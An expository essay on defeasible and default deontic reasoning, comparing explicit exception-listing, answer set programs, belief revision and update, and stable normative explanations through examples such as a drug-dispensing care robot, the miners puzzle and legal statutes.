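A default rule has a prerequisite, a conclusion and one or more conditions that nothing provable may contradict. *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* (Piazza and Sabatini, 2025) builds a proof system around such rules. Every step of a derivation carries two lists, one of formulas that must follow from the premises and one of formulas that must not. If a new fact makes a formula on the second list follow, the derivation, which Piazza and Sabatini then call a "paraproof", can still be written down but no longer counts as a proof.

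The system combines defaults about facts with norms. In one example, adults are employed by default unless they are university students, and employed people ought to file an income-tax form. If the system is told only that Mary is an adult, it concludes that she ought to file the form. The tax norm has no exception for students, but adding that Mary is a university student still removes this duty because the employment default no longer applies to her. The new fact also creates a duty to pay tuition fees.

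The calculus is credulous, meaning that it accepts any conclusion that belongs to at least one acceptable set of conclusions. Piazza and Sabatini prove that adding norms can never remove such a conclusion, although adding facts can. A new, unranked permission therefore cannot accidentally lift an old ban, but a new norm also cannot override an old one by itself. To make a specific duty prevail, Piazza and Sabatini add the duty's conditions to the second list of the more general rule. For the care robot, the programmer would have to add "unless desensitised" to r2, the kind of edit that a superiority relation avoids.

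Violations require a similar choice. In one example, a manager ought to review a budget and, if she does not, ought not to submit it for approval. Piazza and Sabatini require each duty to be consistent with the facts. Once the facts include that the manager has not reviewed the budget, the duty not to submit it follows, but the duty to review it holds only if that fact is set aside. They leave out this requirement in an example about double parking. The ban then stays in force after the breach, and the driver ought to pay a fine.

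Piazza and Sabatini describe their approach as computationally more efficient than earlier deontic logics, but it cannot be fast in every case unless P equals NP. Its steps require checking that certain formulas do not follow in classical logic. For arbitrary formulas, this is as hard as deciding whether a formula can be true at all, a standard NP-complete problem. Default logic in general has the same difficulty when its rules may contain arbitrary formulas.

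## Why not write every exception into the rule?

Answer set programs and defeasible deontic logic both let a new fact defeat a rule that otherwise stays in force. Carlos Alchourrón, a logician and legal philosopher, thought instead that when a new fact seems to defeat a norm, the norm was never fully stated. His remedy was to state the missing conditions, keep a monotonic logic, and treat any later change as a revision of the premises.

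### Unstated conditions

Alchourrón (1996), in *Sobre derecho y lógica*, gives the example of someone who says that a gas will expand if its temperature rises. The speaker assumes constant pressure without mentioning it. In everyday talk, "if A then B" often means that A is enough for B given assumptions that the context supplies. "If A then B" can then be true while "if A and C then B" is false.

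Alchourrón argued that norms of this kind come at a price. Maranhão (2006), in *Why Was Alchourrón Afraid of Snakes?*, reconstructs the argument. (The snake is the symbol |~, which logicians use for nonmonotonic consequence.) It concerns modus ponens, the inference from "if b then d" and b to d:

1. Suppose a norm imposes a duty in circumstance b, and modus ponens holds for it. Whenever b holds, the duty follows.
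2. If b and some further fact c both hold, then b holds.
3. So the duty follows when b and c both hold, whatever c is.

If a further fact can cancel the duty while the norm stands, then the norm and its condition are not enough to derive the duty, so modus ponens fails for that norm. Some of David Lewis's logics of counterfactuals keep modus ponens and still block the step from "if A then B" to "if A and C then B", but they do not let a norm survive its exceptions. In those logics, a conditional is false wherever its condition holds and its conclusion does not, so the norm would be false in every case where an exception applied.

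Alchourrón at first held that a logic without modus ponens should not be called a logic. He later accepted that some ordinary conditionals lack it, and *Detachment and defeasibility in deontic logic* (1996) defines duties that allow exceptions separately from duties that do not. On his analysis, the stated condition of a duty that allows exceptions is sufficient only together with unstated assumptions. Similarly, someone who reasons from "birds fly" assumes that the bird is not a penguin, and drops the assumption if it proves false. Alchourrón thought that this reasoning leads to the same conclusions as reasoning from "birds that are not penguins fly", though the two sentences differ in meaning. Modus ponens works as usual for the second sentence.

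Alchourrón's main worry was that nonmonotonic logic hides a decision. Suppose one norm requires punishment for killers, another forbids punishing minors, and a ten-year-old kills his parents. To conclude that the court should not punish the boy, somebody has to decide that the second norm prevails. Alchourrón wanted that decision recorded as a change from "punish killers" to "punish killers who are not minors". He warned in a 1993 paper, quoted by Maranhão, that nonmonotonic logic leaves the revision "concealed, and for this reason might be dangerously misleading".

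This objection is weaker against the programs described so far than against nonmonotonic logic in general, because somebody wrote rankings such as `r3 > r2` and the condition `not desensitised` explicitly in the program, where readers can see them.

### The care robot with its conditions stated

Written Alchourrón's way, the care robot's permission requires a request and also that the patient is not allergic, or is desensitised:

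```
permitted  :- requested, -allergic.
permitted  :- requested, desensitised.
forbidden  :- allergic, -desensitised.
must_alert :- requested, forbidden.
```

We need two rules to express the "or". None of the four rules uses negation as failure, so someone must establish every condition before a rule applies, and a new fact can add conclusions but not remove any unless it contradicts an old fact.

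This program reaches no verdict for a patient who has asked for the drug and has nothing else on record. It also reaches none for a patient with a known allergy, because nobody has recorded whether that patient is desensitised. Requiring proof therefore blocks duties as well as permissions, and the robot doesn't call the nurse.

One can restore the original verdicts by adding the assumptions `-allergic` and `-desensitised` to the premises and dropping any that the facts contradict.

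| Facts | Explicit rules alone | Assumptions kept | Explicit rules with those assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| `requested` | no verdict | `-allergic`, `-desensitised` | permitted |
| `requested`, `allergic` | no verdict | `-desensitised` | forbidden, must alert |
| `requested`, `allergic`, `desensitised` | permitted | none | permitted |

The last column matches the original program because, as Maranhão explains, revising a set of assumptions and then reasoning classically is one way to construct a nonmonotonic logic. David Makinson, who developed the theory of revision with Alchourrón, tried for years to persuade him of this connection, without success. For a programmer, the connection means that revising the premises and using defaults can yield the same verdicts. The practical disagreement between the second and last columns is over whether the program may assume anything at all.

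### Can anyone finish the list?

The usual reply to Alchourrón is that nobody can list all the exceptions. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that one should read every rule as if it ended with "unless…". Even "drivers must stop at a red light" has unwritten exceptions, and Californians, unlike Europeans, will assume one for right turns. Alchourrón conceded that nobody can write down exceptions for unforeseen circumstances, so he thought it sensible to leave room for more, and he expected the revising never to end.

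Alchourrón also proposed that a circumstance is an implicit exception to a norm if the lawmakers would have made the exception if they had considered the case. One of his examples is a United States statute that made it illegal to help foreigners immigrate under a prior contract to do work of any kind. A church had hired a British pastor, and the Supreme Court found an unwritten exception for him. On Alchourrón's test, the Court applied the existing norm if the legislators would have made that exception. If they had no disposition either way, the Court made the norm more precise, and if they would have refused, the Court replaced the norm with an incompatible one.

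This may help a judge, but a running program has no access to what its programmer would have said. The open list is equally a problem for rules with defaults. Suppose the drug is dangerous in kidney failure, but no rule mentions kidneys. The original program and the explicit one would both permit the drug for a patient with kidney failure and no allergy. Negation as failure lets a program reach a conclusion when nobody has entered a fact, but it can't add an exception that the programmer didn't think of.

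A better reply is that each exception written into an explicit rule is one more absence that someone must establish. Suppose a rule permitting a drug has 20 exceptions, and the records confirm the absence of each one in 95 per cent of patients, independently of the others. Only about 36 per cent of patients then have all 20 absences confirmed. The rest get no permission, though most of them may be free of the conditions that the records failed to rule out.

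This reply fails on a small ward with complete records. Alchourrón describes a method for such closed domains. For example, three things matter in a dispute over the transfer of property: whether the seller acted in good faith, whether the buyer did, and whether the buyer paid. These give eight possible cases, and the norms are complete if they settle all eight.

Suppose the staff record each of the ward's three properties, `requested`, `allergic` and `desensitised`, as true or false. The explicit program permits the drug in three of the eight cases and forbids it in two. It does neither in the other three, where the patient could safely have the drug but has not asked for it. Checking the cases therefore shows that the programmer forgot to decide whether the robot may offer the drug unasked. In all eight cases, the explicit program and the original one derive the same conclusions about permission,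 prohibition and the alert.

If an entry is missing on such a ward, someone can go and find out. Alchourrón distinguishes missing facts from gaps in the norms. If we don't know whether Andrés paid Pedro for a house, the law may still cover both possibilities, and we just don't know which one is true. On the closed ward, the explicit rules look like the better choice. They never permit the drug merely because a field is empty, and the staff can fill it in.

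### The cost of rewriting

Explicit rules also have to change whenever someone finds a new exception. When the hospital learns that desensitisation can lapse, defeasible deontic logic needs one more rule and one more ranking. In the explicit program, the first line below replaces an old rule and the second is new:

```
permitted :- requested, desensitised, -lapsed.
forbidden :- allergic, lapsed.
```

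The records also need updating, because a desensitised patient with an allergy has no permission until someone enters `-lapsed`. On the small ward this might take an afternoon, and staff would have to check patients they ought to check anyway. With thousands of interacting rules, doing it by hand would be slow and error-prone.

Software could do part of the rewriting. Maranhão defines an operation called refinement, which keeps a rule only for cases where a defeating condition is absent. Someone who believes that water boils at 100°C and then sees it boil at a lower temperature in La Paz can keep the belief for sea level. One version of refinement finds every condition in the theory that leads to the opposite conclusion and adds the absence of each to the rule. A programmer could therefore write exceptions separately and generate the explicit rules from them. Someone would still have to decide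 which of two conflicting norms gives way, the same judgement a superiority relation records.

Not every exception belongs in the rule. García Yzaguirre (2023), in *Non-Application and Justified Violation of Norms*, finds that legal theorists use "defeasibility" for two different things. A judge may reinterpret a norm narrowly so that it no longer covers the case, or may justify not applying it. Writing the exception into the rule's condition suits the narrow reading, but it would misdescribe a judge who leaves the norm unchanged and sets it aside.

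Even on the closed ward, the explicit program fails if the record contains `-allergic` and the patient then has an allergic reaction. Adding `allergic` contradicts the record, so there is no answer set until someone deletes the old entry. The original program never needed `-allergic` on record, and without that entry it would have withdrawn the permission.

### Can any finite set of rules be enough?

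Alchourrón and his critics all work with finite sets of rules that people extend as they learn. Moral particularists doubt that any such set could be adequate. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, argues from holism about reasons, the view that a consideration that favors an action in one context may be irrelevant, or count against it, in another. In his example, I have borrowed a book from you, which is normally a reason to return it to you. When I learn that you stole it from the library, my having borrowed it from you is no longer any reason to return it to you.

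According to *Particular Reasons* (Berker 2007), particularists deny that anyone can state in finite terms when a feature of a case gives rise to a reason. If they are right, adding defaults is no more promising than adding conditions.

John Horty, whose default logic has already come up, replies in *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) that a default can itself be the subject of other defaults. Some set the priorities among defaults, so context can weaken a reason. Others exclude a default altogether, and its condition then stops being a reason. Horty's 2012 book of the same title develops the account at length. In the care robot's notation, exclusion might look like this:

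```
reason_to_give     :- requested, not excluded(request).
excluded(request)  :- delirious, not excluded(delirium).
excluded(delirium) :- signed_before.
```

A patient's request is normally a reason to give the drug. If the patient is delirious, the request is not a reason, unless the patient signed it before the delirium began. An allergy outweighs the request, but the request is still a reason. These three rules are general and finite in number, yet whether a request counts as a reason depends on the context, as holism requires.

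Horty's reply therefore blocks the inference from holism to particularism, but it does not show that any finite set of defaults gets morality right. A particularist can accept all three rules and ask about a patient who signed under pressure from relatives. A fourth rule would cover that, and another case might then call for a fifth. The two sides disagree about whether this ever ends, and neither a working model nor a string of examples can settle it.

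On the closed ward, the list of exceptions ends. With three yes-or-no properties, a table of eight lines covers every case, even if a property's effect on the verdict changes from line to line. There are 256 ways to fill in the table with "permitted" and "forbidden", and each is a finite set of rules. Holism therefore causes no trouble once the list of relevant properties is fixed. Particularism, like Hart's "unless", is a threat only because the list may be missing a property.

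### What an empty field does to a permission

In this dispute, as in the railway crossing case, the builder has to decide whether a permission still holds when information is missing.

Blocking the permission still leaves the robot with a default. A robot that withholds the drug because its program cannot derive `permitted` still relies on negation as failure, but now in the software that acts on the verdict. New facts that contradict nothing on record can still change the robot's behaviour, but only from withholding the drug to giving it.

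Nor does a builder have to treat every condition alike. Here is a rule that mixes the two approaches:

```
permitted :- requested, -allergic, not recalled.
```

Staff must establish that the patient has no allergy, but nobody has to prove that the manufacturer hasn't recalled the batch. Whether a condition needs proof depends on how much harm a wrong assumption would do and how easily someone could check it.

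## Was the earlier permission mistaken, or did something change?

On Monday the care robot's program permits the drug for three patients, Ana, Ben and Carla, and each gets a dose. On Thursday it forbids the drug for all three.

- Ana has been allergic since childhood. On Wednesday her family doctor sent an old test result, and a nurse entered `allergic`.
- Ben had no allergy on Monday. Monday's dose sensitised him, as a first dose of some drugs can, and on Wednesday a nurse entered `allergic`.
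- Carla has no allergy but takes a blood thinner. On Wednesday the hospital adopted a rule that forbids the drug to patients on blood thinners.

In Ana's case someone learned a fact that was already true, in Ben's the facts changed, and in Carla's the rules changed. The program can't distinguish Ana's case from Ben's, because the nurse made the same entry for both, but the hospital needs to. Suppose the robot's software recorded after each dose on Monday that the dose was permitted and that nobody needed to watch for a reaction.

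| Patient | What to do with Monday's conclusions | Question about blame |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Withdraw everything that relied on her having no allergy | Why was the test result missing? |
| Ben | Keep them, and withdraw only conclusions about the time since the allergy began | Did anyone know of the risk and ignore it? |
| Carla | Keep the permission, because the old rules were in force | Should the hospital have adopted the rule sooner? |

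Carla's dose on Monday broke no rule, but somebody should still examine her. The hospital presumably adopted the rule because the combination is dangerous, and it was just as dangerous on Monday.

Her Monday verdict also stays true in a strict sense. *A Fundamental Problem of Deontic Logic* (van der Torre and Hansen, 2008) explains that philosophers usually regard norms as neither true nor false, but that a statement about what the norms permit can be either. "Carla may have the drug" was a true statement about Monday's rules, and Wednesday's rule does not make it false.

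### Revision and update

The theory of belief change treats Ana and Ben differently. In 1985, Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and Makinson proposed conditions that any reasonable change of belief should meet. In response, Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon argued in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992) that no single set of conditions suits every application. They distinguished revision, which takes in new information about a world that has stayed the same, from update, which changes beliefs to match a world that has changed. For example, a database command to raise Joe's salary by 5 per cent is an update.

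The choice can affect a verdict. Suppose a smudged label shows that a patient, Dan, is allergic to exactly one of two antibiotics, A and B. Then the system receives a message that Dan is allergic to A.

- **As a revision**, the message narrows down what was already the case. One of the conditions for revision requires keeping all the old information if the new information is consistent with it. Dan is therefore allergic to A and not to B, so B is safe.
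- **As an update**, the message reports a change. A standard method takes each situation that was possible before and alters it as little as it can. If Dan was already allergic to A, nothing changes. If he was allergic to B, he is now allergic to both. Nobody knows whether B is safe.

An answer set program that simply receives the new fact behaves as if it were a revision. The smudged label gives two rules:

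```
allergic_a :- not allergic_b.
allergic_b :- not allergic_a.
```

These rules have two answer sets, one for each allergy. Adding the fact `allergic_a` leaves only {allergic_a}, so a program that permits an antibiotic in the absence of an allergy to it will then permit B. If Dan has only just become allergic to A, he may still be allergic to B, and taking it could kill him.

Often nobody knows which kind of change has occurred. *An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates* gives the example of a reasoner who believes that a bird called Tweety has a broken wing and then gets evidence that it hasn't. The wing may have healed (an update), or the belief may have been wrong from the start (a revision), and the evidence alone doesn't show which. The paper therefore doesn't strictly separate the two. That is reasonable for a method that only needs correct present beliefs, but a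 hospital also has to decide how to treat the permission given on Monday.

### Two dated facts

Suppose Ben had a negative allergy test on Monday, and a nurse recorded that too. His record then contains both `-allergic` and `allergic`, so the program has no answer set. Deleting the older entry removes the contradiction, but if somebody then asks the program about Monday's dose, it derives that the dose was forbidden, and the rule `must_call_doctor :- given, forbidden` reports a violation that never happened.

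Dates prevent both errors. With Monday as day 1 and Wednesday as day 3, the record becomes:

```
-allergic(1).
allergic(3).
```

These facts are consistent, and both can stay on record permanently. For this reason, Friedman and Halpern argue in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* that the usual contrast between static and changing worlds is somewhat misleading. Revision depends on the statements being static, even if the world changes. Moving a block can change the truth value of "the block is on the table" but not of "at time 0 the block is on the table." They show that replacing every statement with dated versions of it brings Katsuno and Mendelzon's update very close to revision.

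Once facts have dates, a contradiction points to an error. If Ana also had a negative test on Monday, her record would contain `-allergic(1)`, and the family doctor's result would add `allergic(1)`. Both facts are about Monday, so a later change can't explain the conflict, and one of the tests must have been wrong.

Dates leave gaps, however. To say anything about Tuesday, the program needs a rule that carries facts forward:

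```
-allergic(T+1) :- -allergic(T), not allergic(T+1).
```

It concludes from this that Ben was not allergic on Tuesday, although the allergy may well have started then. Friedman and Halpern find the same bias in update generally. Update assumes that abnormal events happen as late as possible, so it explains each observation by a recent change. In Ben's case, this places the start of the allergy after Tuesday's dose, which favors whoever gave it. An inferred date of onset is therefore weak evidence about blame. Telling the causes apart requires a log that records the date a fact began to hold, the date somebody entered it, and the version of the rules in force.

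### Newer rules over older ones

Changes to rules raise the same difficulty as changes to facts. Leite and Slota (2021), in *A Brief History of Updates of Answer-Set Programs*, start from a small program for planning an evening:

```
go_home       :- not money.
go_restaurant :- money.
money.
```

The agent has money and plans to go to a restaurant. Then two newer lines arrive:

```
not money :- robbed.
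robbed.
```

A "not" in the head of a rule means that the program should stop concluding something. If the programmer puts all five lines into one program, the old fact supplies `money`, the new rule excludes it, and the program has no answer set. The intended result is that the agent has been robbed, has no money and goes home.

Many methods get this result through the causal rejection principle. Eiter, Fink and colleagues study it in detail in *On Properties of Update Sequences Based on Causal Rejection*. To test a guess, these methods discard each older rule whose head contradicts the head of a newer rule, if the newer rule's conditions hold in the guess. The remaining rules must then yield the guess as usual. In the example, the rule about robbery removes the old fact `money`. *Exception-Based Knowledge Updates* (2017) describes the principle as inertia for rules, meaning that a rule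 stays in force until a newer one directly contradicts it.

The care robot's permission contains the condition `not forbidden`, so the hospital could deal with Carla by adding `forbidden :- blood_thinner`. Another hospital may have written its permission without that opening:

```
permitted  :- requested.        % older
-permitted :- blood_thinner.    % newer
```

Running both rules together leaves no answer set for Carla, and deleting the older one would take the permission away from everybody. Under causal rejection, the newer rule disables the older one only for patients on blood thinners. If Carla stops taking hers, the older rule applies to her again. Leite and Slota's legal example has the same structure. One regulation lets institutions sign small contracts without a public offer, and a later one denies this to publicly funded foundations that have not filed last year's tax return.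 Lawyers settle such conflicts by *lex posterior*, the principle that a later law repeals an earlier one that conflicts with it.

Ranking rules by age saves the work of ranking them by hand, but age is a poor guide to importance. Suppose the older program had also contained `-permitted :- allergic`, and the hospital later added a rule that dying patients may have the drug on request. The new permission would override the ban for a dying patient with an allergy, whether or not anyone had considered that case. There is a similar risk if the software ranks facts by date of entry. If a clerk scans Ben's negative test from Monday into an undated record on Friday, the test becomes the newest entry and overrides the record of his allergy.

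According to Leite and Slota, update assumes that each piece of information was correct when it arrived, while revision assumes only that it is better than what came before. So an empty update should change nothing, but an empty revision may still repair a contradiction. They also find that many methods for updating logic programs behave more like revision.

Correcting an error requires an operation that retracts a statement without asserting its opposite. Slota, Baláž and Leite, in *On Strong and Default Negation in Logic Program Updates (Extended Version)*, consider two sensors that report `p` and `-p`, which leaves the program without an answer set. If the sensor that reported `p` is found to be faulty, the update `not p` should cancel its report and leave the other in place. One earlier method still found no answer set after this update, and their semantics fixes that. At the railway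 crossing, updating with `-train` once a train has passed would make the driver cross even if another were coming, while `not train` only removes the old evidence, so the driver listens again. Likewise, if Ana's laboratory had mixed up its samples, the correction should remove `allergic` without adding `-allergic`, since nobody would have tested her.

Slota and Leite (2013), in *On Condensing a Sequence of Updates in Answer-Set Programming*, report that a sequence of updates cannot, in general, be merged into one program of ordinary rules with a single head, though it can be with richer kinds of rules for the two methods they study. Keeping the dated sequence avoids this problem and preserves Monday's rules for questions about Monday.

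A new fact can also be a reason to change a rule. In *Rightful Machines*, Wright (2018) argues from Kant that when strict legal duties conflict, the law needs revising, and we should not think of ourselves as forced to violate one of the duties. On this view, an allergic patient with a doctor's order for the drug exposes a fault in the hospital's rules. Wright also holds that public authority, not individual judgment, should settle such conflicts, which suggests that the robot should report the conflict rather than change its own rules.

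### An abandoned newborn

Under the British Nationality Act 1981, a person born in the United Kingdom is a citizen if, at the time of the birth, the father or mother is a British citizen or settled in the country. Nobody can check this for a newborn whom a passer-by finds abandoned, so the Act presumes that the infant was born in the country to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into rules. They ran the part on acquiring citizenship, some 150 rules, on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. Their rule for foundlings, much simplified, is:

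```
citizen :- foundling, not -uk_birth, not -qualified_parent.
```

Each of the last two conditions contains both kinds of negation. The foundling is a citizen if the program cannot derive that the birth took place abroad or that neither parent qualifies. Applying the closed-world assumption here, with the line `-qualified_parent :- not qualified_parent`, would reverse the provision, because unknown parents would count as unqualified and the foundling would not be a citizen. Sergot and colleagues avoided this by having the program ask the user whether the parents were unqualified only after both had been identified.

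Suppose the parents turn up years later, and neither was a citizen or settled in the country at the time of the birth. Sergot and colleagues write that the earlier conclusion "would have to be withdrawn". They add that the drafters do not seem to have anticipated this, because the Act has no provision for it.

The foundling's case resembles Ana's. The parents' status at the birth was fixed all along, and only the evidence is new. The rule doesn't take into account when the contrary is shown, so once the program has the new fact, it no longer derives that the foundling was ever a citizen under this section. By then the foundling may be thirty, with a passport and a child whose citizenship depends on having a British parent. The program no longer derives the child's citizenship either, unless that citizenship has another basis, such as the foundling having been settled in the country when the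 child was born.

A programmer could instead record when the evidence was produced and let the citizenship last until that date. That would treat a discovery as a change in the world, and it would fit badly with another of the program's rules, which says that a living person stops being a citizen only through renunciation or deprivation. The programmer has no authority to decide which treatment is correct, because that is a legal question.

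The Act provides for a real change in the parents' status. A child born in the country who is not a citizen becomes entitled to registration as a citizen, on application, if a parent becomes a citizen or settles there while the child is a minor. The new fact creates an entitlement from then on but does not change the child's earlier status.

### Ten miners and two shafts

Was it right to say on Monday that Ana could have the drug? A case in *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) shows why the question is difficult. The paper takes the case from Derek Parfit, who credits Donald Regan. Floodwater threatens ten miners, who are either all in shaft A or all in shaft B. The rescuers don't know which, and they have enough sandbags to block only one shaft.

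| Action | Survivors if the miners are in A | Survivors if the miners are in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 |

It seems clear that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. It also seems true that they ought to block A if the miners are in A, and B if the miners are in B. But the miners are in one of the two, so it appears to follow that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts.

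An objectivist holds that people ought to do what is best in light of all the facts, known and unknown, and so denies that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. But this "ought" gives them no guidance. Telling them to do whatever is probably best does not help, because they know for certain that blocking neither is not the best option. Spencer (2021), in *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'*, says they subjectively ought to do what they know is objectively wrong.

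A subjectivist holds that people ought to do what is best given what they know at the time. This view fits the rescuers' own decision but can't account for advice. Suppose someone who knows that the miners are in A tells the rescuers, "No, you ought to block A." The adviser is plainly disagreeing with them, but if "ought" depended only on what the rescuers knew, the adviser's statement would be false.

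Many philosophers reply that "ought" has an objective sense and a subjective sense. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that two senses are too few. They imagine an adviser who doesn't know where the miners are but knows from the flow of the water that blocking A will save nine of them wherever they are. This adviser's "ought" is based on neither the rescuers' information nor all the facts. Ana's case could have the same structure. If her allergy was recorded on a paper form in the ward office, Monday's dose was permissible given the robot's information but wrong given the ward's, and whoever left the form there would be to blame.

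Kolodny and MacFarlane's solution is to give up modus ponens as a generally valid rule for "if", though they concede that this may not look like a solution at first. "If the miners are in A, we ought to block A" describes what the rescuers ought to do once they add that location to their information, and the miners' being in A does not by itself add it. Caso (2025), in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*, summarises the underlying claim as the view that dependence on a body of information is essential to the meaning of words like "ought".

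### Which "permitted" does a program compute?

Makinson distinguished three readings of a plain statement that something is obligatory, which Ciabattoni and colleagues take up in their work on explanations. It may mean obligatory given no information about the world, given current information, or given complete information. They report that the first reading has prevailed in deontic logic. They set aside complete information as too demanding and prefer current information. Applied to Ana on Monday, the readings give different results:

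| Information | Facts | Verdict on the drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | neither permitted nor forbidden |
| Current | `requested` | permitted |
| Complete | `requested`, `allergic` | forbidden |

A program's verdict is relative to the information in the record when the program runs. On this reading, Monday's permission was correct and remains correct for Monday's record, since Thursday's prohibition applies to a different record. The hospital can accept this and still conclude that the drug was unsafe for Ana on Monday.

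But a programmer can also intend `not allergic` to mean that the patient has no allergy, one of the two readings of negation that Denecker and colleagues describe. The output then implies that the program's information is complete, which was already false for Ana on Monday. Both programmers would have written identical rules, so only their documentation can show whether Monday's output was an error.

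Even a program meant to express current information can fail to do so if it represents uncertainty as a choice between answer sets. The miners case shows how:

```
block_a       :- in_a.
block_b       :- in_b.
block_neither :- not in_a, not in_b.
```

With no facts, the program correctly derives `block_neither`. Now the programmer adds the true information that the miners are in one shaft or the other:

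```
in_a :- not in_b.
in_b :- not in_a.
```

The program now has two answer sets, {in_a, block_a} and {in_b, block_b}, and neither contains `block_neither`. Each answer set fixes the miners' location, so "not" no longer tests whether the rescuers know it. The correct rule would have to check that neither location is a sceptical conclusion, which an ordinary "not" cannot do. A robot that acted on either answer set would give up the certainty of saving nine miners for a chance of saving ten.

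## Which permissions would survive any further fact?

Some of a program's verdicts would stand whatever else was added to the record. For example, if a patient's record contains `requested` and `desensitised`, the care robot is still permitted to give the drug even if someone later enters an allergy.

A verdict is stable if no consistent addition of facts would change it. More precisely, let F be the facts on record, and let Q contain F and every fact that someone could still add. A verdict v is stable if

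v follows from the rules and F′ for every consistent F′ such that F ⊆ F′ ⊆ Q.

A set of facts is consistent if it does not contain both a statement and its strong negation. Recording `-allergic` therefore rules out adding `allergic` later. Since F is one of the sets F′, a stable verdict must already follow from the current record.

### Testing the care robot

The direct way to test a verdict is to list the open facts and run the program with each combination. Suppose the robot's only fact is `requested`, and the open facts are `allergic` and `desensitised`. Staff may record each open fact as true, as false or not at all, which makes nine possible records. Neither `-allergic` nor `-desensitised` appears in the robot's rules, so a false entry has the same effect as a missing one, and four runs cover all nine records.

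| `allergic` | `desensitised` | Verdict on the drug |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | permitted |
| no | yes | permitted |
| yes | no | **forbidden** |
| yes | yes | permitted |

The permission fails in one of the four combinations, and a single failure is enough to make it unstable. Some combinations may be much more common than others, so the fraction of combinations in which it holds is not the probability that it holds.

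A nurse who can answer one question may or may not settle the matter:

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is the patient allergic? | forbidden for now, so ask about desensitisation | permitted, and stable |
| Is the patient desensitised? | permitted, and stable | permitted for now, so ask about the allergy |

If a patient is known to be desensitised, the permission is stable even if nobody ever finds out about the allergy. A prohibition is stable only if the patient is known to be allergic and known not to be desensitised.

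The order of the questions affects how many the nurse has to answer. If 10 per cent of patients are allergic and 2 per cent are desensitised, asking about the allergy first takes an average of 1.1 questions per patient, compared with 1.98 if the nurse starts with desensitisation.

Trying every combination of open facts soon becomes slow, since 20 facts give 1,048,576 combinations. In a stratified program, counting the negations between each open fact and the verdict can reduce this to a single run. The worst case for the verdict includes every open fact with an odd count and none with an even count, because facts with an odd count can only remove the verdict. If the verdict holds in that case, it holds for every combination. For `permitted`, the worst case is an allergic patient without desensitisation, and the permission fails.

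This shortcut does not work for a fact with both kinds of path to the verdict, such as `fever` in the version of the program with the rule about chemotherapy. A tester has to run the program both with and without such a fact, so each one doubles the number of runs.

A stable verdict can still be wrong. The test covers only the facts in Q, so it cannot show that kidney failure matters if nobody has listed it. It also assumes that the current record is correct. If a laboratory mixes up two samples and a nurse enters `-allergic` for an allergic patient, the permission is stable even though it is dangerous.

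A verdict can also be right without being stable. Rescuers who don't know which shaft the miners are in ought to block neither, even though learning the location would reverse that verdict. A stable verdict gives an agent a reason to stop asking questions, because no further fact would change it.

### Explanations that new evidence cannot undermine

Stable verdicts matter in legal practice. A party in court wants to present facts that the other side cannot undermine by adding more, and a business wants to know that it has checked every requirement for a permit. *Stable Normative Explanations*, by Governatori and colleagues, defines this kind of stability for defeasible deontic logic.

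Their motivating example is Part VIIC of Australia's Crimes Act 1914, which lets people keep old, or "spent", convictions secret under certain conditions. One exclusion removes this protection when certain other laws require or permit the body receiving the information to obtain and use it to check people who work, or want to work, with children. A job applicant's permission to stay silent can therefore depend on what a different statute permits somebody else to do.

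For this reason, Governatori and colleagues allow obligations and permissions among the facts. For instance, `O(pay)` can record a duty to pay that comes from outside the rules. They admit only facts that no rule could derive. A set of facts stably supports a verdict if the verdict can also be proved from every larger consistent set. This definition does not say that the added facts must also be underivable, but it needs to, because otherwise anyone could defeat a permission by entering the opposite obligation as a fact.

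They also define two variants. A verdict is "deontically stable" if no added obligation or permission can remove it, although an ordinary fact might. A conclusion has a "stable refutation" if it stays unprovable whatever is added. Weak permission needs the second variant because it depends on a failure to prove a duty.

The idea comes from *Inference to the Stable Explanations* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2022), which deals with defeasible rules without obligations. The paper describes the search for such facts as a restricted form of abduction, which means reasoning back from a conclusion to assumptions that would support it.

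### Does a credit licence give a stable permission?

The Australian credit law example so far includes a ban, a penalty and an exception for people with a licence. The full example in *Stable Normative Explanations* has seven rules. Rules with the arrow `=>C` derive ordinary statements instead of duties or permissions.

```
c1:                          =>O -credit ⊗ penalty
c2: licence                  =>P credit
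c3: agent, principal_licence =>P credit
c4: O(banned)                =>O -credit
c5: insolvent                =>O banned
c6: O(pay), -pay             =>C insolvent
c7: equity                   =>C credit

c2 > c1,  c3 > c1,  c4 > c3,  c7 > c1,  c7 > c4
```

Rule c3 lets someone work under the licence of the person or company they represent. Under c6, c5 and c4, people who fail to make a payment they owe count as insolvent, ought to be banned and must then refrain from credit activity. Under c7, using a credit institution's equity is a credit activity. The logic also applies such rules to permissions, so anyone permitted to use the equity may engage in credit activity.

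Governatori and colleagues state that a licence alone is stable for the permission, but acting under a principal's licence is not. They are right about the principal's licence, because if we add `O(pay)` and `-pay`, the ban applies and c4 beats c3. The permission is still deontically stable, because the ban also requires the ordinary fact `-pay`. They are also right that a permission to use the equity is stable, since c7 beats both c1 and c4.

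The claim about the licence does not follow from the listed rankings. Adding `O(pay)` and `-pay` makes c4 apply to the licence holder as well. Rule c2 beats c1, but no ranking places c2 above c4, and c7 does not apply, so c4 blocks the permission.

| Facts | Explicit permission | Duty to refrain |
|---|---|---|
| `licence` | yes | no |
| `licence`, `O(pay)`, `-pay` | **no** | **no** |
| `agent`, `principal_licence` | yes | no |
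| `agent`, `principal_licence`, `O(pay)`, `-pay` | no | yes |

In the second row, c2 and c4 block each other. The licence holder loses the explicit permission but has no provable duty to refrain, so credit activity is still weakly permitted and carries no penalty. No further fact can remove this weak permission while the licence is on record, because no rule beats c2. A licence alone therefore gives a stable weak permission but not a stable strong one.

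The example also shows a gap in their terminology. They call a case "unstable" only if some addition proves the opposite conclusion. The agent's case is unstable by this definition, but the licence holder's explicit permission is neither stable nor unstable.

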